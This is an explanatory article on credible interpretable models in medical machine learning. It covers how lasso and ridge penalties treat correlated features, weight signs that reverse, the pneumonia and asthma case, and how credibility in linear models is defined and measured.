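# Credible interpretable models and their agreement with established domain knowledge

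## What does it mean for an interpretable model to be credible?

In machine learning, a credible model is an interpretable model whose reasons agree at least partly with well-established knowledge and which predicts no worse than comparable models. "Interpretable" here means that a person can read the model's reasons from its structure. *Learning Credible Models* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2018) gave the term this meaning. The paper had a hospital setting in view, where models estimate each patient's risk of a bad outcome and doctors may ignore a model if its reasons seem odd. Related ideas appeared earlier in credit scoring, marketing and the study of rule-based models.

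### Two models of one infection

*Clostridium difficile* is a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, often in hospital patients who have taken antibiotics. Suppose a hospital has two linear models that estimate each patient's risk of catching it. A linear model multiplies each feature (an input variable, such as the patient's age) by a fixed number called its weight, then adds up the results. A higher total means a higher predicted risk.

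One model puts a large weight on recent antibiotics, a recognised risk factor. The other gives antibiotics a weight of zero and puts a large weight on a billing code for an intravenous drip. In this imaginary hospital, almost everyone on antibiotics gets them through a drip, and hardly anyone else has one, so the two models flag nearly the same patients and are about equally accurate. An infectious-disease specialist would still prefer the antibiotics model at a glance. The drip model would stop working if the hospital switched to tablets.

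Researchers usually compare how often two models are right by their AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of infected patients that a model flags against the share of uninfected patients that it flags, for every possible alarm threshold. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who became infected a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on how a model produces its scores, so two models that score patients in very different ways can have the same AUC.

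Training can produce a model like the drip model because it can choose from many possible sets of weights. Training a linear model means searching for the weights that make the fewest or smallest errors on past patients. The real hospital data that Wang and colleagues used had 4,739 yes-or-no features. Of 143,602 hospital stays, 1.09% ended in a *C. difficile* diagnosis. That is roughly 1,565 cases, or about three features for every case. With that many features, some will match the infected patients by chance. Weights that rely on these chance matches fit the past patients well but predict new ones badly, which is called overfitting.

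The standard remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective, a term that is larger for some sets of weights than for others. Training then minimises the error plus λ times the penalty, where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The lasso penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, and the ridge penalty is the sum of the squared weights (often halved, which makes no important difference). The two penalties behave differently when features are correlated. Suppose the antibiotics feature and the drip feature are identical for every patient. Then only the sum of their weights affects the score, so all three rows below give the same predictions.

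| Weight on antibiotics | Weight on drip code | Score of a patient with both | Lasso penalty | Ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Ridge spreads the weight evenly between the two features. The lasso penalty is the same for every row, but in real data, where the two features never match perfectly, lasso tends to keep one and set the other to zero. Small accidents in the sample can decide which one it keeps. People use lasso anyway because it produces sparse models, which have few non-zero weights, and a doctor can read through a few dozen weights but not 4,739. Neither formula contains any medical knowledge, so swapping the labels "antibiotics" and "drip code" would not change any number in the table.

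### The definition and its loose ends

Wang and colleagues call an interpretable model credible if its reasons are, at least in part, in line with well-established domain knowledge and it predicts at least as well as other models. The antibiotics model meets both conditions. The drip model predicts just as well, but it isn't credible because its reasons are not in line with domain knowledge.

Theמילים "at least in part" are important because a model that only reproduced the textbook would be a waste of data. Wang and colleagues want to keep features that nobody had thought of, provided the data support them. But the phrase doesn't specify how large the part has to be. They concede that credibility is subjective and call their work a first attempt to formalise it, which they do only for linear models.

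"Other models" is also vague. The experiments compare linear models trained with different penalties, so a linear model could count as credible even where a neural network would perform much better. And since the definition refers to what a field currently knows, a model can gain or lose credibility when that knowledge changes, even if its weights stay the same.

### Accuracy, readability and agreement come apart

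A model can be accurate without anyone being able to see why. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes a 2021 study in which Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined deep learning models that detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The models had high diagnostic accuracy, but many relied on text markers on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders rather than signs of disease. It took a dedicated investigation to discover this because a deep network has no short list of weights for a radiologist to check. Grote worries that a clinician who can't tell whether a model's predictors fit medical knowledge won't know when to overrule it.

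A model can also be easy to read and still be absurd. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) give the example of a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anyone can apply this rule correctly, but no meteorologist would take it seriously. The rule would presumably forecast badly too, which makes it easier to dismiss than the drip model, whose accuracy is fine.

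A model can also use only factors that experts accept and still predict poorly. Working with infectious-disease experts, Wang and colleagues identified 264 of 4,739 features as known risk factors for *C. difficile*. They trained one model on only those 264, so every factor behind its predictions was one the experts had approved. Its AUC was 0.598, compared with 0.753 for a model trained with their own method, which had access to all the features but steered weight towards the 264. Given one infected and one uninfected patient, the first model ranks them correctly about 60% of the time and the second about 75%, compared with 50% by chance.

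That result explains why Wang and colleagues will not sacrifice accuracy for agreement. Without the performance condition, the model with an AUC of 0.598 would be the most credible one available, since nothing in it departs from the experts' list. They argue that a model should agree with established knowledge only where the data are consistent with it. Relying on expertise alone would defeat the purpose of learning from data, and experts are sometimes wrong. Agreement should therefore guide the choice only where the data leave it open, as they do between antibiotics and the drip code.

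The case for putting interpretability first is simpler: nobody can compare a model's reasons with a textbook without having the reasons. One could object that software can produce an explanation for an opaque model after the fact, and that an expert could check that explanation. True, but then the expert has checked the explanation, and the model may work differently. (More on this below, under faithfulness.)

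Wang and colleagues give two reasons for wanting models to be credible. Practitioners may be less likely to trust and adopt a model whose explanations conflict with what they know. Correlations can also break over time, so a model based on recognised causes of an outcome may hold up better than one based on their correlates. Both are reasonable guesses, but the experiments tested neither. No clinicians took part in a trial of the models, and the paper doesn't measure whether the credible model held up better over time than the other models.

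### Justifiability, the older idea

Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues (2011), in *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective*, proposed judging models on accuracy, comprehensibility and justifiability. They introduced a measure of justifiability and tried it on credit scoring and on predicting which customers would leave a company. Bibal and Frénay (2016), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations*, a short survey of the field's confusing terminology, define justifiability as an expert's judgement that a model is "in line with existing domain knowledge". They distinguish it from interpretability, on which it depends, and from acceptability. Experts may reject a decision tree with three nodes as too simple, for instance, even though it is easy to read.

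Fürnkranz and colleagues define one model as more justifiable than another if it violates fewer of the constraints that the user's prior knowledge imposes. These constraints can be hard, meaning the model must satisfy them, or soft, meaning it preferably should. A typical one is a monotonicity constraint, which requires that the prediction only rise, or only fall, as a given feature increases. For example, a hospital might require that predicted risk never go down as a patient spends more days on antibiotics.

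This sounds very close to the first half of credibility, and Fürnkranz and colleagues group "credibility" with other notions that involve checking a model against domain knowledge. But counting violations is a weaker test, because a model can avoid them by ignoring a feature. The drip model gives antibiotics a weight of zero, so its prediction doesn't change when antibiotics increase, and it doesn't break a rule that the prediction must never go down. A model that assigns the same risk to every patient breaks no such rule either. Fürnkranz and colleagues write that an empty model like this will "hardly be justifiable", which is surely right, but their definition rules it out only if some constraint requires certain features to be present. The taxonomy of constraints by Martens and colleagues includes preferences for groups of variables, which might meet this need. Wang and colleagues require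 certain features from the start. When several correlated features would serve equally well, they want the model to use the recognised ones.

Martens and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate score, which a user can weigh against justifiability, whereas Wang and colleagues make it part of the definition of credibility. Under their definition, a model that agrees closely with domain knowledge but predicts poorly is not credible.

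### Plausibility and faithfulness

Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more plausible than another if a user is more likely to accept it. By this definition, a model can be consistent with what people know and still fail to convince them. They illustrate plausibility with two learned rules for identifying cities with a high quality of living. One rule picks out cities that have hosted the Summer Olympics, and the other picks out cities with at least 22 companies or organisations and at least one record made there. Both rules separate good cities from bad ones well, are easy to apply, and contradict nothing people know, but users rated the Olympic rule highly and the record-and-company rule poorly.

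Papers define plausibility differently. *CoPA* (2025), which presents a system for explainable medical diagnosis, defines it as the extent to which explanations align with domain-specific human reasoning and appear credible. This is nearly what Wang and colleagues mean by agreement. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses the word for how convincing an explanation is to people, and contrasts it with faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction.

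They think that mixing up the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A persuasive but false explanation may be the worst case. They also describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better at their task because a sensible-looking highlight is a sign of a correct answer, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. The problem also arises with language models that explain their outputs in prose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, notes that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that produced the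 output.

Linear models largely escape this trouble, and a little algebra shows why. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse several competing measures of faithfulness, among them one called infidelity. An explanation assigns a number to each feature; call the list of numbers φ. Change the input x by some amount I, and the explanation predicts that the model's score s will change by φ·I (each number times the change in its feature, summed). Infidelity is the average of the squared gap between predicted and actual change:

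(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

For a linear model with weights w, the score is w·x plus a constant, so the actual change is exactly w·I. If the explanation is the weights themselves, φ = w, the gap is zero for every possible change, which is the best possible result on this measure. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity and two other common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so a perfect score on one of them doesn't settle every question about faithfulness. Still, the weights of a linear model are the whole model apart from the constant, so an explanation that gives the weights leaves out nothing else.

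Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) reach the same conclusion in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, provided the features are on a common scale. Otherwise, the size of a weight is misleading. For example, a weight of 0.03 per year of age and a weight of 0.3 per decade describe the same model. They add that even with a common scale, plausibility to a non-expert is not guaranteed. Jacovi and Goldberg would add that the claim "inherently interpretable" needs to be verified for each kind of model. Researchers once made this claim about attention mechanisms, the parts of a neural network that weigh pieces of the input against each other, but later work cast doubt on it.

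The drip model is faithful by construction. Its weights correctly show that antibiotics have no effect on its predictions, but it would be false to conclude that antibiotics have no effect on the disease. More testing of the same kind won't expose the problem. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) illustrates this with two models that behave alike, only one of which matches the structure of the thing it describes. Measures of reliability and faithfulness give the same results for both because neither measure takes that structure as an input, so information about the structure has to be supplied from outside, as an assumption.

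In a credible model, the outside information is the experts' list of known features. If training steers weight towards antibiotics because experts marked antibiotics, then a large weight on antibiotics in the finished model is poor evidence that the experts were right, because the data were also consistent with a large weight on the drip code.

It also raises the suspicion that credibility is just plausibility for an expert audience. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, treats the pursuit of plausibility in explanations as an ethical issue, because an explanation can convince people even if the model is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. Wang and colleagues also want to convince people, and adoption is the first motive they give, but they do it by changing the model. A doctor who accepts the antibiotics model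 because it uses antibiotics is therefore accepting it for something it really does, unlike the judge with the false explanation.

### A wider use of the same word

"Credible" has a second meaning in the literature. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a predictor credible if it can be trusted to behave as expected once deployed. They are concerned with underspecification, where many models fit and test equally well but reach their predictions in different ways. They look for it with stress tests, which try a model on particular groups of patients, on images from a different camera, or on inputs altered in ways that shouldn't matter.

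A model can be credible in this wider sense without being readable. An opaque network that passed every stress test would be credible for D'Amour and colleagues but not for Wang and colleagues. The reverse can also happen, because a readable model built on recognised risk factors may still fail when a hospital changes how it records them. Like Wang and colleagues, D'Amour and colleagues report that pushing models towards the right kind of reasoning need not reduce accuracy on ordinary test data.

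## Why do interpretable models give reasons that experts reject?

At least four things can lead an interpretable model to give reasons that experts reject. Training may choose arbitrarily between correlated features, give a feature a weight with an unexpected sign, or fit a coincidence in a small sample. The pattern may also be real, as when high-risk patients do better in the data because doctors knew they were in danger and treated them. These problems look much the same to an expert who inspects the weights, but they need different remedies.

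### Lasso keeps one feature and drops its twin

The drip model from the imaginary hospital is a case of arbitrary choice. When lasso's λ is very large, every weight is zero. As λ decreases, the first feature to get a non-zero weight is the one that correlates most strongly with the outcome in this particular sample. If somebody forgot to enter a prescription, the drip code might correlate slightly more strongly than antibiotics and enter first. It then accounts for nearly everything that antibiotics could have accounted for, so antibiotics hardly correlate with the residual, which is the part of the outcome that the model doesn't yet predict. The next feature to enter will be something unrelated, such as age, even if age is a much weaker predictor than antibiotics.

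Statisticians had noticed this behaviour for years before Faletto and Bien (2022) proved it for a simple case in *Cluster Stability Selection*. In that case, a quantity that can't be observed directly has a strong effect on the outcome, and an observed feature has a weaker one. The analyst has two equally good, slightly noisy measurements of the hidden quantity. As the sample grows, lasso almost always selects one of the two measurements first, each with equal probability, and then selects the weaker feature before the second measurement. This is sensible for prediction, because the second measurement would add almost nothing. It is a problem only for someone who wants to interpret the model and knows which measurement matters.

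In the proof, the two measurements become more alike as the sample grows, so extra data never distinguish them. Real features usually keep some fixed difference, so a large enough sample may separate a risk factor from its companion. The more rarely one occurs without the other, the larger that sample must be. If only a dozen patients in the hospital ever had antibiotics without a drip, which of the two the model uses depends on what happened to those patients.

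One check is to run lasso on many random halves of the data and count how often it selects each feature, a procedure called stability selection. But when features are correlated, lasso tends to select only one of them in each run, which lowers the count for each. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) restates this result for the case above, where lasso selects each of the two important measurements in about half of the runs and the less important feature in nearly all of them. The paper adds that this can happen even with only a few features. With ten interchangeable measurements, lasso would select each in about a tenth of the runs. Faletto and Bien simulated something close to this, with 200 observations and 100 features, ten of which had a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden quantity. Those ten were the best single predictors, yet many of the weaker features ranked above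 them.

This is a problem with hospital data because hospitals tend to record important things several times. A course of antibiotics might appear as a prescription, a pharmacy order, a billing code and a drip. A doctor who read the selection counts could wrongly conclude that antibiotics barely matter, because their selections are divided among several variables.

Lasso may drop a feature that experts consider basic. In a prostate cancer dataset, it leaves out the Gleason score, a pathologist's grade of the tumour, and *Accuracy and stability of solar variable selection comparison under complicated dependence structures* (2020) suggests that it would probably drop a different variable if given a fresh sample. Lasso may also keep an irrelevant feature. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) notes that lasso may be unable to distinguish an irrelevant variable from relevant ones that are highly correlated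 with it.

Wang and colleagues measured this disagreement in their *C. difficile* data. They ranked all 4,739 features by absolute weight and computed the average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how near the top the 264 known risk factors ranked. Lasso scored 0.032. Shuffling the features would give about 0.056 (264 divided by 4,739), so lasso did no better than chance at putting recognised risk factors first. Their own method scored 0.204, and its AUC was only 0.007 lower than lasso's. These figures don't show how much of lasso's disagreement with the experts comes from correlation, since some recognised risk factors may be rare or weak in this hospital. But in artificial data where they controlled the correlation, lasso's weights matched the experts' markings less well as the correlation rose.

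### Weights with the wrong sign

A model can keep a recognised risk factor and still give it a negative weight. Suppose a hospital predicts a severity score from days in hospital and days on antibiotics, with all three variables standardised (rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1). In this invented example, the two features have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Taken separately, each goes with more severe illness, with a correlation of 0.5 for days in hospital and 0.4 for days on antibiotics.

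Now fit a linear model without any penalty, choosing the weights that minimise the squared error. Call the weight on hospital days w₁ and the weight on antibiotic days w₂. The best weights have to satisfy two equations:

w₁ + 0.9w₂ = 0.5

0.9w₁ + w₂ = 0.4

The right side of each equation is a feature's correlation with the outcome, which equals the feature's own weight plus the part that comes from its correlation with the other feature. Multiplying the first equation by 0.9 and subtracting the result from the second gives 0.19w₂ = 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05. So w₂ is about −0.26, and w₁ is about 0.74.

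The negative weight is correct as a conditional statement. Among patients who spent the same number of days in hospital, those with more antibiotic days had lower severity scores on average. The weaker feature gets a negative weight whenever its correlation with the outcome is less than 0.9 times that of the stronger one. Hospital days alone would predict a correlation of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 between antibiotic days and severity. The actual correlation is only 0.4, and the negative weight accounts for the difference.

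A doctor is likely to read the negative weight differently, as meaning that antibiotics reduce the severity of illness, but the model doesn't estimate the effect of antibiotics. It doesn't even predict lower severity for the typical patient who has had more of them. Someone one standard deviation above average in antibiotic days is, on average, 0.9 standard deviations above average in hospital days. The predicted severity for that patient is 0.9 × 0.74 − 0.26, or 0.4 standard deviations above average, which equals the original correlation between antibiotic days and severity. The minus sign only matters when comparing patients whose antibiotic days are unusual for their length of stay, and at a correlation of 0.9 there are few such patients.

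The correlation between the features also makes the sign of w₂ hard to estimate. With 100 patients, the standard error of w₂ would be about 0.2, more than twice what it would be if the features were uncorrelated and the model fitted equally well. An estimate of −0.26 could then easily arise when the true weight is zero or slightly positive. If the correlation between antibiotic days and severity had been 0.46 instead of 0.4, the estimated weight would have been positive.

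The sign also depends on the penalty. The table below applies lasso and ridge to the same correlations. (The error is half the mean squared error, the ridge penalty is halved, and λ is 0.1 for lasso and 0.5 for ridge.)

| Penalty | Weight on hospital days | Weight on antibiotic days | Variance in severity explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | −0.26 | 26% |
| Lasso | 0.40 | 0 | 24% |
| Ridge | 0.27 | 0.10 | 22% |

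Three analysts with the same data could therefore reach different conclusions without any of them making a mistake. One could tell a doctor that antibiotics are associated with lower risk, another that they are associated with higher risk, and the third that there is no association, even though their models explain nearly the same share of the variation.

The same thing happens with real data. *Chapter 5 Classification*, part of an online statistics course, fits a model of coronary heart disease to South African patient data. Obesity gets a negative weight and systolic blood pressure has no statistically significant effect, although each is a significant predictor with a positive weight when used alone. Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, say that many linear models have signs that conflict with experts' views because the variables are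 correlated, and that this has led researchers to build models with monotonicity constraints. Such a constraint would rule out the −0.26 above and reduce accuracy only slightly, since hospital days alone explain 25% of the variance, against 26% with both features.

### Coincidences in small samples

Some of the reasons experts reject arise by chance. In a sample of ten patients, five ill and five well, a yes-or-no feature as random as a coin toss has a 2 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 512, chance of separating the two groups perfectly in one direction or the other. Among 4,739 such features, about nine would do so, and about half of those would point the opposite way from what an expert expected. With twenty patients, the expected number drops to about 0.01. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many patients a training method uses when it picks a feature, and some methods use fewer and fewer as they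 go.

Rule learners are an example. In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) studied FOCL, a program that builds if-then rules for telling mildly impaired patients from normal ones. The data came from an Alzheimer's disease registry and included patients' age, sex, schooling and answers on two standard memory and orientation tests. FOCL starts a rule with the single condition that best separates the two groups. It then finds the best second condition using only the patients who meet the first, and so on. By the third or fourth condition, very few patients may be left.

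The first rule in one learned list classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education, didn't know the date and couldn't name a nearby street. A neurologist would count the last two conditions as signs of impairment.

Pazzani and colleagues counted how often this happened. They wrote down the direction that experts expect for each feature: wrong answers and greater age should make impairment more likely, and more education should make it less likely. Over 50 random splits into 210 training patients and 105 test patients, the learned lists contained 4.65 conditions on average, and 2.13 of these went against the expected direction. That's nearly half. The researchers then barred FOCL from using any condition that went the wrong way. Accuracy was 90.7% with the restriction and 90.6% without it, so the strange conditions had contributed nothing measurable. (Two neurologists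 also said they would be more willing to follow the restricted lists.)

The direction of the conditions seems to have mattered to accuracy. According to a footnote in the paper, when Pazzani and colleagues inverted all the constraints, so that greater age, for instance, could only count as a sign of being normal, accuracy fell to 88.1%, a significant drop. On the whole, the data did support the experts' directions, but not strongly enough to keep the unrestricted program from going against them in almost half of its conditions.

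One of the paper's two explanations is that, as the sample shrinks, a misdiagnosed patient or a lucky guess at the day of the week can make a useless question look informative. The paper's figures fit this. Before pruning, which cuts unhelpful conditions, the lists averaged 18.63 conditions, of which 12.13 contradicted medical knowledge, and they were less accurate (86.0%). Pruning removed most of these violations without using any medical knowledge, but left two per list.

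The other explanation is that several conditions can be nearly tied. FOCL always takes the best condition, even if others are statistically indistinguishable from it and one of those would make sense to a neurologist. The number of near-equivalent models can be very large. Pazzani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Murphy and Pazzani used a massively parallel computer to find every decision tree consistent with a set of 20 training examples, and there were over 25,000. Most people would ignore the complicated trees, but on average 20 had five tests or fewer, and there was no way to tell from the 20 examples which of them was right.

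Some violations in these lists may not be flukes. Later rules apply only to patients who matched none of the earlier ones, so a condition that looks backwards may be a correct conditional statement, like the −0.26 above. This can't explain the rule about the date and the nearby street, which came first.

### Treatment that changes the outcome

The best-known example in medical machine learning of a model giving a reason that experts reject comes from a large American project in the mid-1990s. The project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a rule learner trained on the project's data produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors believe the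 opposite, but the rule reflected a real pattern in the data.

The pattern in the data was real. Doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment there worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

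This is dangerous. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die if treated at home, but only 5% die after intensive care, and that the death rate among all other patients is 11%. A model trained on hospital records ranks asthma patients as low-risk because their recorded death rate is 5%, compared with 11% for the others. If the hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, it sends home the asthma patients, and their death rate rises from 5% to 20%. The model was right about the patients in the records, but the hospital needed to know what happens without intensive care, and the records contain few asthma patients who went without it.

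The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. The researchers still decided against trying them on patients. Nobody had found the asthma rule inside a neural network, but the researchers reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the pattern, the neural networks must have too. They knew several ways to repair this fault, such as removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they worried about faults they didn't know about. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also get especially aggressive care, and a neural network might then learn to associate pregnancy with lower risk. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, still uses the episode to explain to economists why interpretability matters.

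Logistic regression also learned, wrongly, that asthma lowers risk, so using a readable model did not prevent the error. But it let anyone see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets with a GA2M, a more flexible kind of readable model. Instead of a single weight, each feature has a curve showing how much it adds to the risk at each of its values. The model also has a heat map for each of a few pairs of features. The final score is the sum of all these parts. The data covered 46 features and 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. The GA2M's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees and is hard to read.

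Asthma again came out as protective, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s study hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these two have the same cause as the asthma pattern, earlier and more aggressive care, but they call for more investigation before anyone edits those parts of the model. That caution seems right, since the graph alone can't show whether the cause is treatment or one of the others in this section. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a conference talk, the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, but it went unnoticed because the rule learner had produced no rule about it.

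The graphs also revealed a quirk in how heart rates were recorded. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded value in that range. Staff had apparently considered these rates normal, and the dataset coded them as 0, the same value it used for rates that nobody had measured. A cardiologist would be right to object to a graph that links a "heart rate of zero" to low risk, but the error comes from the coding.

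An expert can easily edit a GA2M by deleting the asthma curve, or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the rest of the model. Deleting the asthma feature and retraining is riskier, because correlated features can absorb its effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining changes the curves. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are both among the 46 features, so a retrained model could attribute part of the asthma effect to them, where it would be harder to recognise.

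### What more data would and wouldn't fix

Coincidences in small samples and arbitrary choices between correlated features are both forms of underspecification, in which training returns one of several equally good models for reasons that have nothing to do with medicine. D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemics. In the standard model of an outbreak, β is the rate at which infected people infect others and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case numbers grow at the rate β − 1/D, and this rate is all that the early data determine. It is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.4 and D = 5, so the early curves are identical. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 15% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of β and D whose predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart. Epidemiologists deal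 with this by using outside knowledge, such as how long patients carry the virus.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a linear model of real genetic data. The model predicts pressure inside the eye from genetic variants, many of which are nearly collinear, so analysts usually sort the variants into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of the model by choosing the representatives at random. All 1,000 did about equally well on the mainly British population that supplied the training data, but their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds. A version's accuracy on the British test group was only weakly correlated with its accuracy on the others (rank correlation 0.135). The standard way of choosing representatives did no better than the random choices. An expert who objects to an arbitrary choice among correlated features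 may therefore have a practical point, even when the test scores are equal.

The asthma case is different because the data support the unwelcome reason. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of failure structural, and their other example is a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. They note that one can check for it, because models trained in the same way should all show the same defect if the failure is structural, but differ from one another if they are underspecified. The asthma pattern appeared in the rule learner, in logistic regression and, twenty years later, in a GA2M. By contrast, the lasso's choice between two near-identical features can change with the next random half of the data.

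A reversed sign can be due to chance, or it can be accurate but misleading. With 100 patients, the sign of the −0.26 weight is mostly due to chance. With 100,000, it would be firmly established, and the doctor would be objecting to an accurate conditional statement that misleads.

Data from more patients at the same hospitals would only strengthen the asthma pattern. Ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the error either, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. A model corrected for asthma would probably score slightly worse on them but be safer to use. This is a problem for any definition of credibility that requires equal performance on such data, because correcting the asthma weight means departing from the pattern in the hospital's records.

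## How can credibility be defined and measured in a linear model?

In the formal definition by Wang and colleagues, D is the set of all features and K is the set of known features, the ones that experts mark in advance as important for the outcome. A vector r records the marks, with a 1 for each feature in K and a 0 for every other feature. Now let C be any group of features that correlate with one another and are relevant to the outcome. A linear model is credible if it meets two constraints:

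- **Structure:** within each group C, the weights on the known features are dense (mostly non-zero) and the weights on the other features are sparse (mostly zero).
- **Performance:** the model does about as well as linear models trained with other penalties.

If a group contains no known features, the model should use only a few of its features, and it doesn't matter which. If every feature in the group is known, the model should use them all.

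### A group of four features

Suppose that a course of antibiotics in the imaginary hospital appears in a patient's record as four features: a prescription, a pharmacy order, the drip code and a charge for the drip's pump. Experts mark the prescription and the pharmacy order, so r = (1, 1, 0, 0) for this group. Suppose also that the four features always have the same value as each other in a patient's record. The weights in each row below add up to 2, so all seven models make the same predictions and can differ only on the structure constraint.

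| Prescription (known) | Pharmacy order (known) | Drip code | Pump charge | Structure constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Met |
| 1.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | Met |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Met |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not met: a known feature is missing |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Not met: both unmarked features have weight |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Not met: both unmarked features have weight |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Not met: no known feature has weight |

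Some of these verdicts are odd. A doctor would hardly object to the model that uses the prescription and ignores the pharmacy order, because the two record the same event. Wang and colleagues want dense weights because a model might otherwise drop one recognised risk factor merely because it is correlated with another. That makes sense for antibiotics and a long hospital stay, both of which a doctor would expect to see, but less sense for two records of one prescription.

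Whether the row with weights of 0.1 on the unmarked features counts as sparse depends on the threshold, and the definition doesn't set one. When Wang and colleagues report how sparse their models are, they count a weight as near zero if it is below 1% of the largest weight in the model. By that standard, 0.1 is too large to count as near zero, though many people would accept it.

The definition doesn't specify how strongly features must correlate to form a group, either. If antibiotics and the drip code each have a correlation of 0.8 with length of stay, their correlation with each other could be as low as 0.28. All three might belong to one group, or to two overlapping groups. In simulations, researchers can avoid this problem by creating the groups themselves. For the real data, Wang and colleagues write that they don't know how the features divide into groups.

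### What "relevant" allows

The structure constraint applies only to groups of features that help predict the outcome. If the experts also mark two features that record drugs for stomach acid, but neither helps predict the outcome in this hospital, a credible model can give both a weight of zero. Wang and colleagues intend the model to discard a set of features if the experts are wrong about it.

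Without this exception, the definition would require a model to repeat the experts' mistakes. Some later work treats the experts' marks as more certain. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?*, a 2025 comparison of five penalties, applies its lasso penalty only to the weights of concepts not marked as known, on the grounds that the known concepts are established causes of the outcome. Wang and colleagues describe K more cautiously, as features "known (or believed) to be important".

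But relevance is a property of the whole group, which is a problem when an unmarked feature is the better predictor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that severity of illness has a correlation of 0.5 with the drip code and 0.45 with antibiotics, and that the two features have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Since 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, antibiotics add nothing once the model has the drip code. The group is clearly relevant, so the weight should go on antibiotics, but antibiotics alone explain about 20% of the variance in severity, compared with 25% for the drip code alone.

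If a fall from 25% to 20% is too large to count as comparable performance, the antibiotics model fails the performance constraint and the drip model fails the structure constraint. There may then be no credible linear model. Wang and colleagues would presumably accept the drip model here, because they say informally that a credible model selects known features "if the relationship is consistent with the data". Their formal definition doesn't include this condition for a group that is relevant as a whole.

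### Measuring the shape of the weights

For a pair of correlated features, one known and one unmarked, Wang and colleagues use the log ratio:

log |weight on known feature / weight on unmarked feature|

Equal weights give a log ratio of 0, and a higher value means the known feature has more of the weight. With natural logarithms, weights of 2 and 0.02 give log 100, or about 4.6, and swapping them gives −4.6. If the unmarked feature's weight is exactly zero, the ratio is infinite. Wang's (2022) dissertation, *Using Expert Interpretation and Reasoning to Guide Model Selection in Machine Learning*, keeps the same definition and measures, and the log ratios it reports for a pair of identical features are all finite. The highest is 14.54, which would mean the known weight was about two million times the other. The training method adjusts weights in small steps, so it probably left tiny weights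 where the theory predicts zeros.

Larger groups need a measure that compares all the weights with r. Take the absolute value of each weight in the group and divide by their total, so that the results add up to 1. Call this list p. Do the same to r, and call the result q. In the four-feature group, q = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one such list is from another, is

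KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

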